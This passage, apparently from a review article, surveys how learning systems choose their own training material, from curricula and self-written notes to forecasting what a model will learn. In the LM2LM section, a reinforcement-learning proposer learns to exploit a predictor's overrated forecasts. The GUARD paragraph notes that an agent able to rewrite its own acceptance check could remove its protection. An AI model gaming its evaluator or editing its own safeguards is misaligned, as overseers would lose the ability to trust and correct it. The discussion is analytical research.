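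They tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a world they designed for the test. The agent can pick up objects, use water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. Whether a goal is possible depends on which objects are present, so the agent can't grow a lion if there is no water. Of 25,000 goals, about 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved picking something up, 800 growing plants, 175 growing herbivores and only 25 growing carnivores.

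Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four older ways to estimate progress. Two regularly stop training to test the agent, either on every goal or on a sample from each group of similar goals. The other two use only the results of practice, again either for each goal or for each group. An expert has to define the groups in advance, and here the expert put all the impossible goals in a group of their own.

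In tests with up to 100,000 goals, MAGELLAN estimated success about as accurately as testing the agent on every goal would have, without any extra test attempts. The reference group-testing method made 2,048 test attempts per group after every 1,000 practice attempts. Both testing methods were too slow for the main experiment, in which agents practised for 500,000 attempts. There, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success on every kind of achievable goal; tracking each goal separately and choosing goals at random did not. Tracking the expert's groups was faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because a random choice among groups rarely picks the group of impossible goals.

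The researchers also checked how well each method predicted the agent's success on goals it had never practised. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success, where 1 means completely wrong.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
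| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that tracks each goal separately predicts zero for any new goal. Its predictions for carnivores were perfect only because its agents never learned to grow one, so zero was correct. MAGELLAN did almost as well as the methods that use expert-defined groups of goals, without needing those groups as input.

This ability also helped when the researchers replaced all the goals partway through training. In one test, the agent was learning to grow carnivores when the goals changed, and MAGELLAN carried on with the new carnivore goals about as well as the method with expert groups. In another, the agent had stopped improving at anything, so MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the method with expert groups was quicker to find something new to learn.

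MAGELLAN estimates how much the agent has recently improved at a goal, even one it has never tried. It does not simulate the future, so it cannot estimate how much the agent would improve with practice, and it could make the same mistake as the arithmetic system. Once only 20% of goals are picked at random, those picks land on a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 attempts. MAGELLAN probably found these goals sooner because the descriptions of growing a lion and growing a cow are similar, so progress on herbivores also raised its estimates for carnivores. Progress on a prerequisite would not raise its estimate for the skill it unlocks if their descriptions were nothing alike.

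Researchers have suggested ways to look further ahead. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes, as future work, measuring changes in how well an agent does after briefly adapting to a task. This would detect a skill on which the agent still scores zero but which it could now learn quickly. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* proposes having a language model reason about effects that are hard to estimate from scores. For example, a language model could easily work out that long multiplication is worth trying once a system has learned its times tables.

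Voyager does something similar in the video game Minecraft. It uses a language model to propose its next task from a record of what it can already do, and it did better than a curriculum designed by experts. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, describe it as a partial exception among self-improving agents, because in most of them people have fixed the rule for what to learn next. But even Voyager can't change how it learns the skills it chooses.

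### Problems solved half the time

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often use an even simpler rule, which needs only the model's current success rate. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

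Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is p. A right answer is 1 − p above it and a wrong one is p below it, so the variance, or average squared distance from the average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is one half.

| Chance of solving the problem | Variance | Chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers |
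|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |

GRPO usually divides the distance between each answer's reward and the average reward by the standard deviation. If p is the fraction of attempts that solve the problem, the average size of the result is 2√(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 1 for a problem solved half the time and falls to 0.6 for one solved a tenth of the time. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses this peak to explain why problems solved half the time give the strongest training signal.

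The rule can also be read as a crude forecast of future progress. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its chance of success follows the S-shaped curve p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). A small increase in w raises p at the rate p(1 − p). A training step that follows this slope changes w in proportion to p(1 − p), so it raises p by about the learning rate times [p(1 − p)]². One step therefore raises p nearly eight times as much when p is 50% as when it is 10%.

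But the forecast assumes that every problem is equally learnable. Long multiplication at 0% success would get no practice, just as it would under past progress. The television problem also returns. A model that guesses the result of a coin toss is right half the time, so the toss gets the highest possible score, and so does a yes-or-no question whose marking is arbitrary. As a possible remedy, Inamdar and Anderson (2026), in *Level Up*, use a series of increasingly capable models to look for problems that become consistently easier from one model to the next, which a coin toss never does. Training on these problems from easier to harder was the most efficient way they found to bring a model up to the next level.

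### Tests of the medium-difficulty rule

A system needs to know its success rate on a problem before it can apply the rule, but finding out by trial uses much of the computing the rule is meant to save. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) predicts the rate during training and aims for problems near 50%. In tests on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines several numbers to make a given one, targets of 30% and 70% gave worse results. The lower target filled the training batches with problems the model never solved, and the higher one with problems it always solved.

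Methods that score a problem from the model's past attempts at it can't score a new problem. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor that takes a question the model hasn't attempted and estimates how much the model's scores on it would vary. A planner needs this kind of forecast, although it predicts how strong the training signal will be, not what the model will learn from it.

A strong signal doesn't guarantee a better model. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and ran each method with three random seeds.

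| Training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.44% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.22% |
| Always those solved 37.5–62.5% of the time | 64.49% |
| Gradually harder, up to those solved 25–50% of the time | 65.91% |
| The same, then those solved 12.5–37.5% of the time | 64.05% |

Always choosing medium problems was no better than ordinary training. Moving on to somewhat harder problems gave the best result with every seed, but moving on to even harder ones erased the whole gain. The differences are small, since 1.5 percentage points is about 20 of the 1,319 test questions. However, the comparison slightly favours the methods that did worse, because the researchers reported those methods' best scores on the test set but used separate problems to choose when to stop the gradual method.

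Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary training run. Of the 270 that began in the medium range, only 56 were still in it at the end, so estimates of difficulty go out of date quickly. The order fixed before training relied on such outdated estimates but still came second. The overall ranking of problems changed much less than the membership of the medium range, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and end.

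### When order makes no difference

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), the largest study of curricula, found that the order of training examples usually doesn't matter. The researchers trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and scored each image by how reliably models that had not trained on it could classify it. Training began with a small set of the easiest images, the hardest images, or a random selection, and gradually added the rest on one of 180 schedules.

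Many of these schedules beat the average ordinary training run. But anyone who tries 180 schedules will get some good results by luck, so Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times and picked the best results. No curriculum did significantly better than those, and random order did as well as easy-to-hard order. The networks also tended to learn the images in a similar order without any curriculum, so a curriculum may have little to add.

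Curricula did help when training was very short, such as a single pass through the images instead of a hundred, and when the researchers made some labels wrong by shuffling between 20% and 80% of them. In at least two of the cases with wrong labels, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images.

That result helps explain why MAGELLAN succeeded and random choice failed. In an ordinary image dataset, every example is learnable, and a network that trains for long enough will see each one many times, whatever the order. In Little-Zoo, an agent that picks goals at random spends 80% of its time on impossible ones. Most of MAGELLAN's advantage probably comes from avoiding the impossible goals, and little from the order in which the agent practised the rest.

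### Order in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see each pretraining document only once, much like Wu and colleagues' shortest runs, so order might matter more for them. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using six measures of text difficulty. The better curricula matched random order's best performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps. When a fixed dataset was sorted from easy to hard, most of the lead had gone by the end of training. The gains lasted better, reaching up to 3.5%, when training began with a curriculum and then switched to random order. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) describes a simple mathematical model in which a curriculum similarly speeds up learning but improves the final result only modestly.

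Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, whereas developers normally reduce it towards the end of training. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted documents so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the best ones last. This clearly beat random order when the learning rate was constant, but most of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell in the usual way. In their standard set-up, the rate ended at one three-hundredth of its peak, so the best documents hardly changed the weights. When they kept the sorted order but reduced the rate less and averaged the weights from the last part of training, the average benchmark score was 1.64% higher than with random order and the usual schedule.

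*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found, in over 250 runs that moved from general web text to mathematics, that the best time to introduce the mathematics depended on the learning rate schedule. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, mixing in the mathematics early gave the best final results on mathematics. With a constant rate, it was better to save all the mathematics for the end. A planner that predicts a document's value without knowing the learning rate at that point can therefore get even the ranking wrong.

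The effect of ordering training data also depends on model size. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted the same text by three measures of vocabulary and trained models on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Sorted text made training more stable than random order in models of up to 160 million parameters, but the difference had narrowed by 410 million. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, web pages and scientific abstracts, so difficulty may not explain the effects even in small models. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), training on the same warm-up data in three orders changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.4%.

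Small effects like these are hard to tell from luck. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 761 fine-tuning runs on mathematical skills. The largest effect of teaching one skill before another was 6.2 percentage points. When they repeated that comparison twice, they got effects of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction. Doubling the data was more dependable and added 4.6 points. Alternating between two skills beat teaching them one after the other by 4.8 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from not forgetting the first skill. A system that samples goals in proportion to absolute progress gets some of this benefit automatically, because it mixes goals and returns to those where success has fallen.

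Most of these curricula sort data by a fixed property of the text, such as its vocabulary, rather than by what the model would learn from it. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) uses data attribution to estimate each example's influence on the model, then sorts by that estimate. On small datasets, this ordering beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of language model and 4.6 for another. These results are the best from several versions of the method, so a typical gain would be smaller. The most influential examples tended to be the easy ones.

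*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to planning with a forecast. The researchers tested a finished model on the data from each stage of its training to see which it had retained best. With some learning-rate schedules, the best-retained stage came well before the end. They then trained new models with the same high-quality data placed at different points, and the models did best when the data was placed where retention had been highest. The retention curve depends mainly on the learning rate, the batch size and one other training setting, so developers can predict it and decide where to put their best data before training starts.

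## Gathering and preparing material before it is needed

Most of the curricula above choose among tasks and documents already collected. A system can also collect new documents, write its own training material, or work through a text before anyone asks about it. This takes effort before the benefit is clear. Some systems predict what they will know afterwards, some do the work first and then test the result, and others follow a fixed rule.

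Fetching every web page and discarding most of them is wasteful, so a crawler has to judge pages before fetching them. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) describe Craw4LLM, a crawler that ranks links by their estimated usefulness for pretraining. It reached over 95% of the performance possible with ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models could design such filters around their own gaps.

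### A model that writes its own training notes

A language model can usually answer questions about a short passage in its prompt, yet fine-tuning it on the same passage may teach it almost nothing. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, saw this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training on a passage and 33.5% afterwards. Their system, SEAL, teaches the model to write better training material:

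1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times.
2. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the passage and each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system trains the original model to write lists like the one that produced the best copy.

The table shows accuracy without the passage, after two rounds of this training. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages together.

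| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The wording of the request mattered at least as much as the training. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways rather than list its implications, accuracy was 49.4%. SEAL training then raised it to 55.6%.

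SEAL learns from real updates rather than simulated ones. It calculates each reward by fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five sets of notes for each and three repeats requires 750 of these trials, which take about six hours on two processors. After training, the model writes notes without trying them out. It has learned what useful notes look like, but it doesn't forecast how much a given set would teach it. The method also needs questions and answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

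In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to fine-tune itself on visual puzzles, for instance by adding rotated copies of the examples or changing the learning rate. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before SEAL training. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and it solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

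Two successors from 2026 gave the model control over other parts of the update. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write both the notes and the request that prompts them, and choose some training settings. The model's best accuracy was 45.1%, against 50.3% with the human-designed rewriting request. The model soon began proposing very similar requests. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier attempts helped for a while, but could also make the requests lose variety faster.

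Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, instead had the model choose which of its layers to update. For each passage in a sequence of 50, their system, SCoL, fine-tunes ten candidates, keeps the best, and moves on to the next passage with the changed model. It scores each candidate by

accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

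where λ sets how much forgetting counts. The trained model then chooses its layers once per passage, with no trials. It learned new passages better and retained old ones better than a model that the researchers fine-tuned on one passage after another in the ordinary way.

### Forgetting after self-chosen training

SEAL's reward has no such penalty. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

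An update can also do harm that appears only after the next update. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) had models attempt mathematics or programming problems and correct their mistakes. A program checked the corrections, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on two that passed. They made three candidate updates this way and picked the best on a development set. Each candidate then generated its own corrections and trained on them. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, averaged across the practised skill, less familiar problems in the same field, and general knowledge.

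| Model | After the chosen update | After one more update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

The further declines in the two Qwen models are small enough that they could be chance. For Llama-3.2-3B, the second update lowered accuracy on the practised skill by 6.5 points but hardly changed general knowledge, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed the damage. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, since the share of its mathematics answers without a readable number rose from 4.5% to 10.2%. The training was also unusually narrow, with each update presenting its two examples 400 times in total. Picking the update with the best immediate score is a greedy choice, and Dutta and colleagues have not shown that any forecaster can do better.

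Researchers have tried several ways to limit such damage. The 2026 study *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* tested the common remedy of penalising a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The penalty did not prevent collapse, and it could tie the model to a version that was already damaged. Going back to the best saved version worked much better. After further training from that version, the model solved 81% of programming tasks, compared with none after further training from the collapsed version.

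Other systems keep new knowledge apart from old. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and stores each lesson in a small set of extra weights, which the system loads only after the original model fails a task. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) periodically unlock new weights and move recent knowledge into them. The model then practises on material it has written itself. These designs protect old knowledge without having to predict what an update would damage.

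### Choosing texts for a single question

SIFT comes closer to simulating future knowledge. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose texts for fine-tuning a model just before it responds to a particular prompt. The usual method, nearest-neighbour retrieval, takes the texts most similar to the prompt. If someone asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has, this method may return one sentence giving his age and another giving his date of birth. SIFT picks the sentence about his age and one about his children.

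It does this by calculating how uncertain the answer would still be after training on a set of texts:

remaining uncertainty = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here k lists how similar each chosen text is to the question, K lists how similar the chosen texts are to one another, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the method avoids redundancy. Suppose both sentences about age have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and the sentence about children has 0.6. The two age sentences count as identical to each other and unrelated to the one about children. With λ at 0.01, adding the first age sentence lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.37. Adding the second would then lower it only to 0.36, while adding the sentence about children instead would lower it to 0.01.

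The formula uses only similarities, so SIFT can compare texts before any training. In effect, it picks the text expected to give the most information about the answer. But the calculation is based on a simplified model of the network, in which predictions depend linearly on a fixed numerical summary of each text. The real network then trains for one step on each chosen text.

The researchers tested SIFT on the Pile, a collection of text from 17 sources. For each prompt, they used it to choose 50 texts out of 210 million. The table shows a small GPT-2 model's error in predicting text, as a percentage of its error without the extra training.

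| How the system chose texts | Error |
|---|---|
| SIFT | 73.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.3% |
| Most uncertain of the 200 nearest | 80.2% |
| The single nearest text, repeated | 133.3% |

The last row shows that redundant training can do harm as well as waste time. SIFT's advantage varied widely by subject. On grant applications it cut the error to 53.8%, against 84.9% for nearest neighbours, while on legal texts the two methods did equally well. Selecting from 1,000 candidate texts added less than 5% to the retrieval time.

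The predicted uncertainty correlated at about 0.4 with the model's actual error after training. This makes it a weak predictor for any single prompt, but Hübotter and colleagues found it good enough to decide when to stop training. Their adaptive version stops once the predicted improvement no longer justifies another step, so a difficult prompt gets more training than a greeting.

### Practice problems for a target task

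The same idea can be used to select practice problems. In *Learning on the Job*, SIFT uses the questions in a test, without their answers, to pick 1,000 related problems from a pool of about 265,000. The researchers trained models on this test-time curriculum with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,000 problems picked at random. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

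| Test | Before | Random problems | Selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.7% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7% | 22.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.1% | 56.5% | 58.4% |

Most of the improvement came from practice of any kind, and selection added between 2 and 9 points. Across three models and seven tests, practice on the selected problems gave higher scores in 18 of 21 comparisons. Some of these differences are tiny, and each AIME test has only 30 questions. The reported scores are the highest each model reached during training, so every method looks somewhat better than it would in use.

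The system makes its forecast once, before practice begins, and doesn't revise it as the model improves. SIFT's formula describes learning from a text, so it is only a rough guide to what a model would learn from its own attempts at a problem. It also doesn't account for difficulty. When the researchers extended the system to select problems of suitable difficulty as well, weaker models learned faster.

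### Working on a document before anyone asks about it

A model can prepare for questions without changing its weights. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) have a model reason about a document while it waits for a question. They tested this by splitting mathematics problems into background and a question. The model first reads the background, such as the rules of a game, and writes down inferences that might be useful. When the question arrives, these notes replace the background in the prompt.

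With the notes, models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. But on school mathematics, models with the largest reasoning budgets did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained material irrelevant to the question. In a test on real software projects, notes cut the tokens needed by up to a third when the budget was small, but a model with a large budget did better without them.

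These comparisons leave out the work of writing the notes. To include it, Lin and colleagues counted each token produced while a user waits as ten times as expensive as one produced in advance, since fast responses need more expensive computing. Preparation then cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 when there were ten questions about the same text, but it was poor value when there were only a few.

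Preparation also helped more when the questions were predictable. The researchers used another language model to measure how probable each question was, given the background, and sorted them into five groups. The advantage of preparation grew from the least predictable group to the most predictable. But the predictable questions were also much simpler, so predictability may not explain the whole difference.

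The system tries to predict what someone might ask, but it prepares every document the same way, without estimating how much its notes would help or deciding whether to write any.

### When preparation pays

A simple calculation shows what such an estimate would need. Suppose that preparing a document costs C, that the notes are relevant to each later question with probability p, and that they save s whenever they are relevant. Over N questions the expected saving is Nps, so preparation pays if

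N > C / (p × s)

If the notes take 6,000 tokens to write and save 2,000 on each relevant question, they reduce total token use after more than six questions when half of all questions are relevant, and after more than 30 when only a tenth are. If question-time tokens are priced at ten times as much as preparation tokens, both thresholds are ten times lower, so a single question is enough on average when half are relevant.

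If the model has to read its notes for every question, relevant or not, each question also incurs a cost r, and the condition becomes N > C / (ps − r). At equal prices, if r is equivalent to 100 tokens, the threshold rises from 6 to about 7 when half the questions are relevant, and from 30 to 60 when a tenth are. If r is as large as ps, preparation never recovers its cost. For a system that fine-tunes itself, C should also include the expected damage to its other skills.

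The formula assumes that preparation only saves effort, but sometimes an answer is impossible without it. *Wide Learning* (Chen, 2026) constructs a case in which a program must answer a yes-or-no question and has one attempt to find the right address, among 1,024, for a diagnostic test that reveals the answer. Without preparation, it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the address, and if it fails it has to guess. After studying 16 solved examples, it can work out every new address, run the test and answer correctly. A planner should score this kind of preparation by how much it improves the final decision, as value of information does.

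### Should a system plan its own learning?

People decided much of how every system above learns. Liu and van der Schaar argue that this will eventually hold such systems back. Metacognition is their term for an agent's control of its own learning, which they divide into knowing its abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the plan worked. Metacognition is extrinsic when people fix these things in advance and intrinsic when the agent decides them as it learns. It can count as intrinsic even if people built the agent to make such decisions.

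They give two reasons why a fixed loop may stop working. First, the agent may move to a different kind of task. STaR, for example, trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the final answer is correct, which works for mathematics but is of little use for learning fine movements. Second, the agent may outgrow the loop. If a model grades its own work, the loop becomes less effective once the model gets better at solving problems than at checking solutions.

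| System | What the system decides | How it judges the choice |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The wording of its training notes | Real trials during training, none afterwards |
| SCoL | Which layers to update | Real trials during training, none afterwards |
| SIFT | Which texts to train on | Predicted uncertainty |
| Test-time curricula | Which problems to practise | Predicted uncertainty, calculated once |
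| Sleep-time compute | What to write in its notes | No estimate |

By this standard, all five systems are mostly extrinsic. People chose the learning method and the measure of success, and none of the systems can decide that it needs a different method.

It is less clear that this makes them worse. In the most direct test, by Cheong and colleagues, a model with more control over its own training did worse than one using a request written by people. But the experiment covered one kind of task, with only one round of self-improvement per trial, while the argument concerns agents that keep learning as their tasks change. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, beat a curriculum designed by experts, but only in that game. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic study.

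The results of Dutta and colleagues give the argument some support, because the same training recipe was nearly harmless for one model and damaging for another. But adapting the recipe isn't easy. Neither using fewer training steps nor applying a rule that updated the Qwen model but not the Llama model brought a clear improvement.

Two surveys from 2026 draw the distinction differently. Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if it runs repeatedly without ongoing human supervision, even if people designed the loop and supplied a separate model to grade the results. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) classifies SEAL as meta-learning, in which a system uses its performance after learning to improve the way it learns. This is fair because SEAL does get better at one part of its own learning. The difference between extrinsic and intrinsic is therefore one of degree.

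*GUARD* (2026) describes a system that goes further by changing part of its own learning method. Its agent improves by editing its own written instructions while the underlying model stays fixed. It tries several edits at once, compares the best with the worst, and uses the comparison to rewrite the prompt that generates its edits. A check designed by people then accepts an edit only if its gains outweigh its losses. None of the 19 accepted edits caused a regression, although the formal guarantee covers only the agent's own review scores. An agent that could rewrite the check could also remove its protection, which is a reason to keep part of the loop under human control. Liu and van der Schaar favour dividing control between people and agents.

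## How planning on predicted learning goes wrong

GUARD tests each edit before accepting it, so a wrong forecast does little harm. Most planners cannot test everything, because they forecast to avoid trying every option. They act on estimates that contain errors, and picking the option with the best estimate tends to favour one whose value has been overestimated by a large amount.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

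Suppose a planner compares 100 datasets, all of which would improve a model by the same amount. Its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The dataset with the highest estimate is then the one the planner overestimates most, by about 2.5 on average. That is half the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives as 5.015.

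Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples, where the overestimate is 0.85 with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. It also shrinks when all the estimates contain the same error, since a shared error favours no option.

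The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that estimate is right on average. The chosen option's true value can't be higher than the best option's. So on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

A planner can still benefit from searching more datasets, despite the error in its estimates. Suppose the datasets' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. Among ten datasets, the one with the highest estimate has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. Among 100 datasets, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is error in both cases, but the wider search finds a better dataset on average.

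A wider search significantly harms planning when it adds options that are much harder to forecast. Suppose a planner can estimate the value of 100 familiar datasets well, then adds ten unfamiliar ones that it can't estimate well. The true values vary by the same amount in both groups.

| Datasets | Standard deviation of the error | Highest estimate, on average | True value of that dataset, on average |
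|---|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 unfamiliar | 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

The planner will usually choose an unfamiliar dataset and lose most of the gain it could have had. The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. If the average dataset is worth 0, this means multiplying each estimate by

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

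The factor is 0.8 for the familiar datasets and 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. This reduces the estimates from 2.8 and 4.9 to 2.2 and 0.5, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar datasets. If a planner makes this correction properly, its results match its estimates on average. The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is knowing where the probabilities should come from. A record of past forecasts and results can supply them for familiar data, but there is little record for unfamiliar data, where the correction matters most.

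### A model trained on another model's forecasts

Reinforcement learning can search intensively for a predictor's mistakes, because it rewards whatever the predictor rates highly and repeats this thousands of times. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their system, LM2LM, trains a language model to propose changes to the training of much smaller ones, such as a different learning-rate schedule.

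Testing every proposal would take far too much computing. Training one 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on a single processor, and the researchers estimate that a typical course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such tests, at a cost of more than $16 million. LM2LM therefore relies mostly on forecasts:

1. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small model, its standard training recipe and the results of some earlier changes. It then proposes new changes.
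2. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, has the records of real experiments in its prompt. It estimates how much each change would lower the small model's loss.
3. Reinforcement learning makes proposals with high predicted gains more likely. It also rewards variety and penalises repeats.
4. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of training, the system carries out between 31 and 38 highly rated new proposals and adds the measured results to the predictor's prompt.

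The predictor began with 100 records. To test whether the later checks mattered, the researchers also trained a proposer with a predictor that kept only those 100. At several points, they ran each proposer's proposals for tasks outside its training and counted how often the predictor had ranked two proposals in the right order, which guessing would do half the time.

With fixed records, accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128. With new results added, including a fourth round of checks after step 96, accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69. The two proposers had learned to propose different things by then, so the researchers also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 128, accuracy was 0.44 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

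An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than chance, probably because training had steered the proposer towards changes the predictor overrated, so that a high rating had become a sign of a large overestimate. By then, 55% of the proposals that the predictor's ratings encouraged were actually worse than their group's average, up from 18% at step 16.

One change to a model called NanoChat shows how this happened. It altered how much text the model reads before each adjustment of its weights, and none of the original 100 records covered it. On the researchers' reward scale, the predictor rated the change between +0.7 and +1.25, but its measured value was about −1.46. At the start, about 30% of the proposals for NanoChat included it. With fixed records, that share rose to 79% by step 64. With checks, the change was tested seven times in the first round and made the model worse in five of those tests. The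 predictor's rating fell to −1.66, and the share fell to 8% by step 64.

The table shows the final results for ordinary language models, which predict text one piece at a time. Each method made four proposals in each of 60 test situations, and the researchers ran every proposal. Gains are reductions in loss, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Source of the proposals | Real experiments used | Average gain | Average gain of the best of four |
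|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0 | −7.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol with records in its prompt | 300 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Trained, with checks on random proposals | 200 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| LM2LM, with checks on highly rated proposals | 200 | 17.1 | 23.4 |

LM2LM also came first on diffusion language models, which fill in missing words rather than writing from left to right. It cost about $56,000, including training the proposer, which is less than the $60,000 needed to collect 300 records. About four fifths of its total gain in the table came from the Qwen3 models, which supplied 12 of the 60 situations. Without them, its average was 4.4, still ahead of the best rival's 3.1. On NanoChat, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average, even with the overrated change mostly gone.

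The comparison with random checks is harder to interpret than it looks. Random checks did not catch the NanoChat change until the second round, after step 40, and its share still rose to a peak of 80% at step 48 before the proposer adjusted. But most of the final difference came from another family, OLMo. The first random batch included a change to OLMo's design that happened to help on the one task where the researchers tried it. The predictor began to favour this change, which ended up in 53% of the proposals for the OLMo test situations and did harm there. OLMo supplied 29 of the 60 situations, and the difference on those 29 is large enough to account for the whole gap between random and highly rated checks.

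The advantage of checking the highest-rated proposals therefore depends heavily on one misleading record, which another random batch might not have contained. Another version received 100 extra random records before training and no checks during training. It averaged 14.8, which is closer to LM2LM's average than to that of the version with random checks. The evidence that a predictor needs fresh results is much stronger than the evidence about which proposals to check. The OLMo case also suggests testing a surprising success on a second task before relying on it.

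### Missing hypotheses

The NanoChat error was easy to correct because the predictor could interpret the result. A harder problem occurs when a system's model is misspecified, meaning that the truth is not among the hypotheses it can represent. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) explains why misspecification is especially harmful when a system chooses its own data, since the system relies on its model both to choose the data and to learn from them.

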